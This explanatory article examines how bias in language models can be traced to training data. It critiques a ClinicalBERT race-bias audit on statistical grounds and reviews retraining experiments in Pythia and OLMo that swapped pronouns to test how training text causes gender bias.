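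For the audit, Soetan inserted descriptors such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how each descriptor changed the probability of words such as "refused" and "agitated", compared with "White male". Soetan then checked whether each word was more or less common in notes on patients of the race named in the descriptor than in notes on white patients.

Of the 32 statistically significant differences in the model, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "requested" occurs 8.46 times per 10,000 tokens in notes on Black patients and 4.49 times in notes on white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan calls such contradictions "bias amplification". Thaler and colleagues use the term for a change in the size of an imbalance, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

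The 21 contradictions are weaker evidence than they seem. If the model's associations were unrelated to the notes, about 16 of the 32 would contradict them, and 21 or more would do so by chance about one time in 18. Many of the findings also overlap. For example, the results for "requested" with Black men and with Black women count as two contradictions, but both depend on the same figure for Black patients.

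The word counts also appear to be tiny. Every published rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is the rate for one occurrence in 2,100 tokens. The other rates similarly suggest about 2,400 tokens of notes on Hispanic patients, 13,000 on Black patients and 89,000 on white patients. By comparison, *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023), a survey of medical language models, reports that ClinicalBERT's developers used 2 million notes.

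If these estimates are right, "agitated" occurred six times in the notes on Black patients. With five occurrences, its rate would have fallen from 4.62 to 3.85, below the 4.38 for white patients, and two contradictions would have become agreements. The audit's tables list 13 of the 21 contradictions, and seven of those 13 would disappear with one more or one fewer occurrence of the word involved.

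The published figures are also inconsistent. In the main table, "compliance" is more common in notes on Black patients than in notes on white patients (7.69 against 5.17), but an appendix gives the opposite order (6.43 against 8.21).

The two sides of the comparison also measure different things. Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's record but tested the model with words such as "Black". A nurse may write several pages about a Black patient without using the word, and the model could not learn anything about "Black" from those pages. A fairer comparison would count how often "refused" appears near "Black" in the notes.

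### Why the clinical match is only partial

The audited model was trained on two other bodies of text before MIMIC-III. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), which introduced the model, describes several versions, and Soetan tested one of those built on an earlier model called BioBERT.

According to *Transformers in Healthcare*, BioBERT started from BERT, a general language model, and was then trained on biomedical research papers. *BERT-based Ranking for Biomedical Entity Normalization* (2019) notes that BERT had been trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books.

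The audited model was therefore trained on encyclopedia articles, books and research papers before any clinical notes. Its associations with "Black" or "Asian" could come from any of these texts, but Soetan counted terms only in the notes. An auditor could separate the sources by running the same test on BERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, since an association already present in BERT cannot have come from the hospital's notes.

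### Why correlation on matched text is not proof of cause

A base model's only source of information about nurses is its training text, so any link it makes between nurses and women must come from that text in some form. But even if careful counts from that text correlate with the model's behavior, the correlation cannot show which feature of the text is responsible.

Sentences about nurses often contain "she", and they also tend to appear near women's names and phrases such as "her husband". These features rise and fall together, so a count of any one of them would correlate with the model's behaviour. If a developer balanced the pronouns but left the names alone, the model's bias might hardly change.

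Merullo and colleagues counted terms in the exact sequences their model had been trained on, but declined to make causal claims because testing them would have required costly retraining on altered text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect as a measurable change in a model's behaviour that results when researchers change one property of the data under controlled conditions, even if that property is not the only cause.

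### Changing the pronouns in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the experiment by repeating only the end of training. They restarted four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a late checkpoint and trained each on the last 7% of its text again, in the same order but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this with the last 21%.

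Because everything else stayed the same, any consistent difference between the original and retrained models should come from the pronouns. Two models trained on different corpora would differ in many other ways.

On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to which occupation, every retrained model chose the stereotyped answer less often than the original. The largest one went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias was also lower on a second test, especially in the larger models, although that test's scores fluctuated and may not be reliable. The models' general language ability hardly declined.

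This is good evidence that the frequency of pronouns affects a model's behaviour. It is less useful as a guide to how a developer should balance a corpus, because the edit removed masculine pronouns everywhere, not only near occupations. The test may also make the model look less biased than it is. If half of the test's stereotypes are about women, a model that always chose "she" would give the stereotyped answer half the time and so appear unbiased.

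A less drastic edit keeps each original sentence and adds a copy with the genders swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes this method for news sentences that mention any of 60 occupations. The edited text has equal numbers of male and female versions of each sentence, which is closer to what most developers would want.

### Newer retraining experiments

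Nadkarni and colleagues made a more selective change to the training of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They looked for occupations on which the model showed bias in WinoBias sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The task is to identify whom the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it does not, so accuracies of 80% and 60% would give a bias of 20 points.

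They then edited only documents that mention those occupations. In one run they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones for stereotypically male jobs, and in a separate run they did the reverse for stereotypically female jobs. Bias fell in both runs and for both sizes of model, with a larger drop in the smaller model, which had been more biased before the edits. Since the edit worked in both directions, the effect does not depend on adding "she".

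The researchers repeated each run three times, both with the edited text and with the original. Training the same checkpoint on the same text in the same order gave slightly different results each time, which they attribute to how the work is divided among many processors. An auditor who relied on a single run could therefore mistake a small random change for an effect of the edit.

The edited stretches were short and came early in pretraining, between steps 2,000 and 2,150 for the larger model, and the researchers tested the models immediately afterwards. The effect might fade as the model trains on more unedited text. The results for OLMo 7B and OLMo 3 suggest that post-training could also overwhelm it.

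Co-occurrence can leave much of what a model learns unexplained, as a related experiment shows. Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that the models had just learned, such as the capital of France, and went back to the stretch of training before each model first got them right. They replaced the documents containing both terms, such as "France" and "Paris", and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

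Accuracy dropped to that level only after replacing every document that mentions either term, 17% to 44% of the text. Replacing that much text also changes the mix of topics in the training data, which makes the cause harder to identify. However, accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the loss was not just a general decline in the model's ability.

The models must therefore have learned part of each fact from something other than the co-occurrences in that stretch of text. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest earlier text, or chains of documents that connect the two terms indirectly. Models could learn stereotypes in the same way. A model might link nurses with women partly through documents that mention nurses and hospitals, and others that mention hospitals and women. An auditor searching for "nurse" and "she" together would not find these documents.
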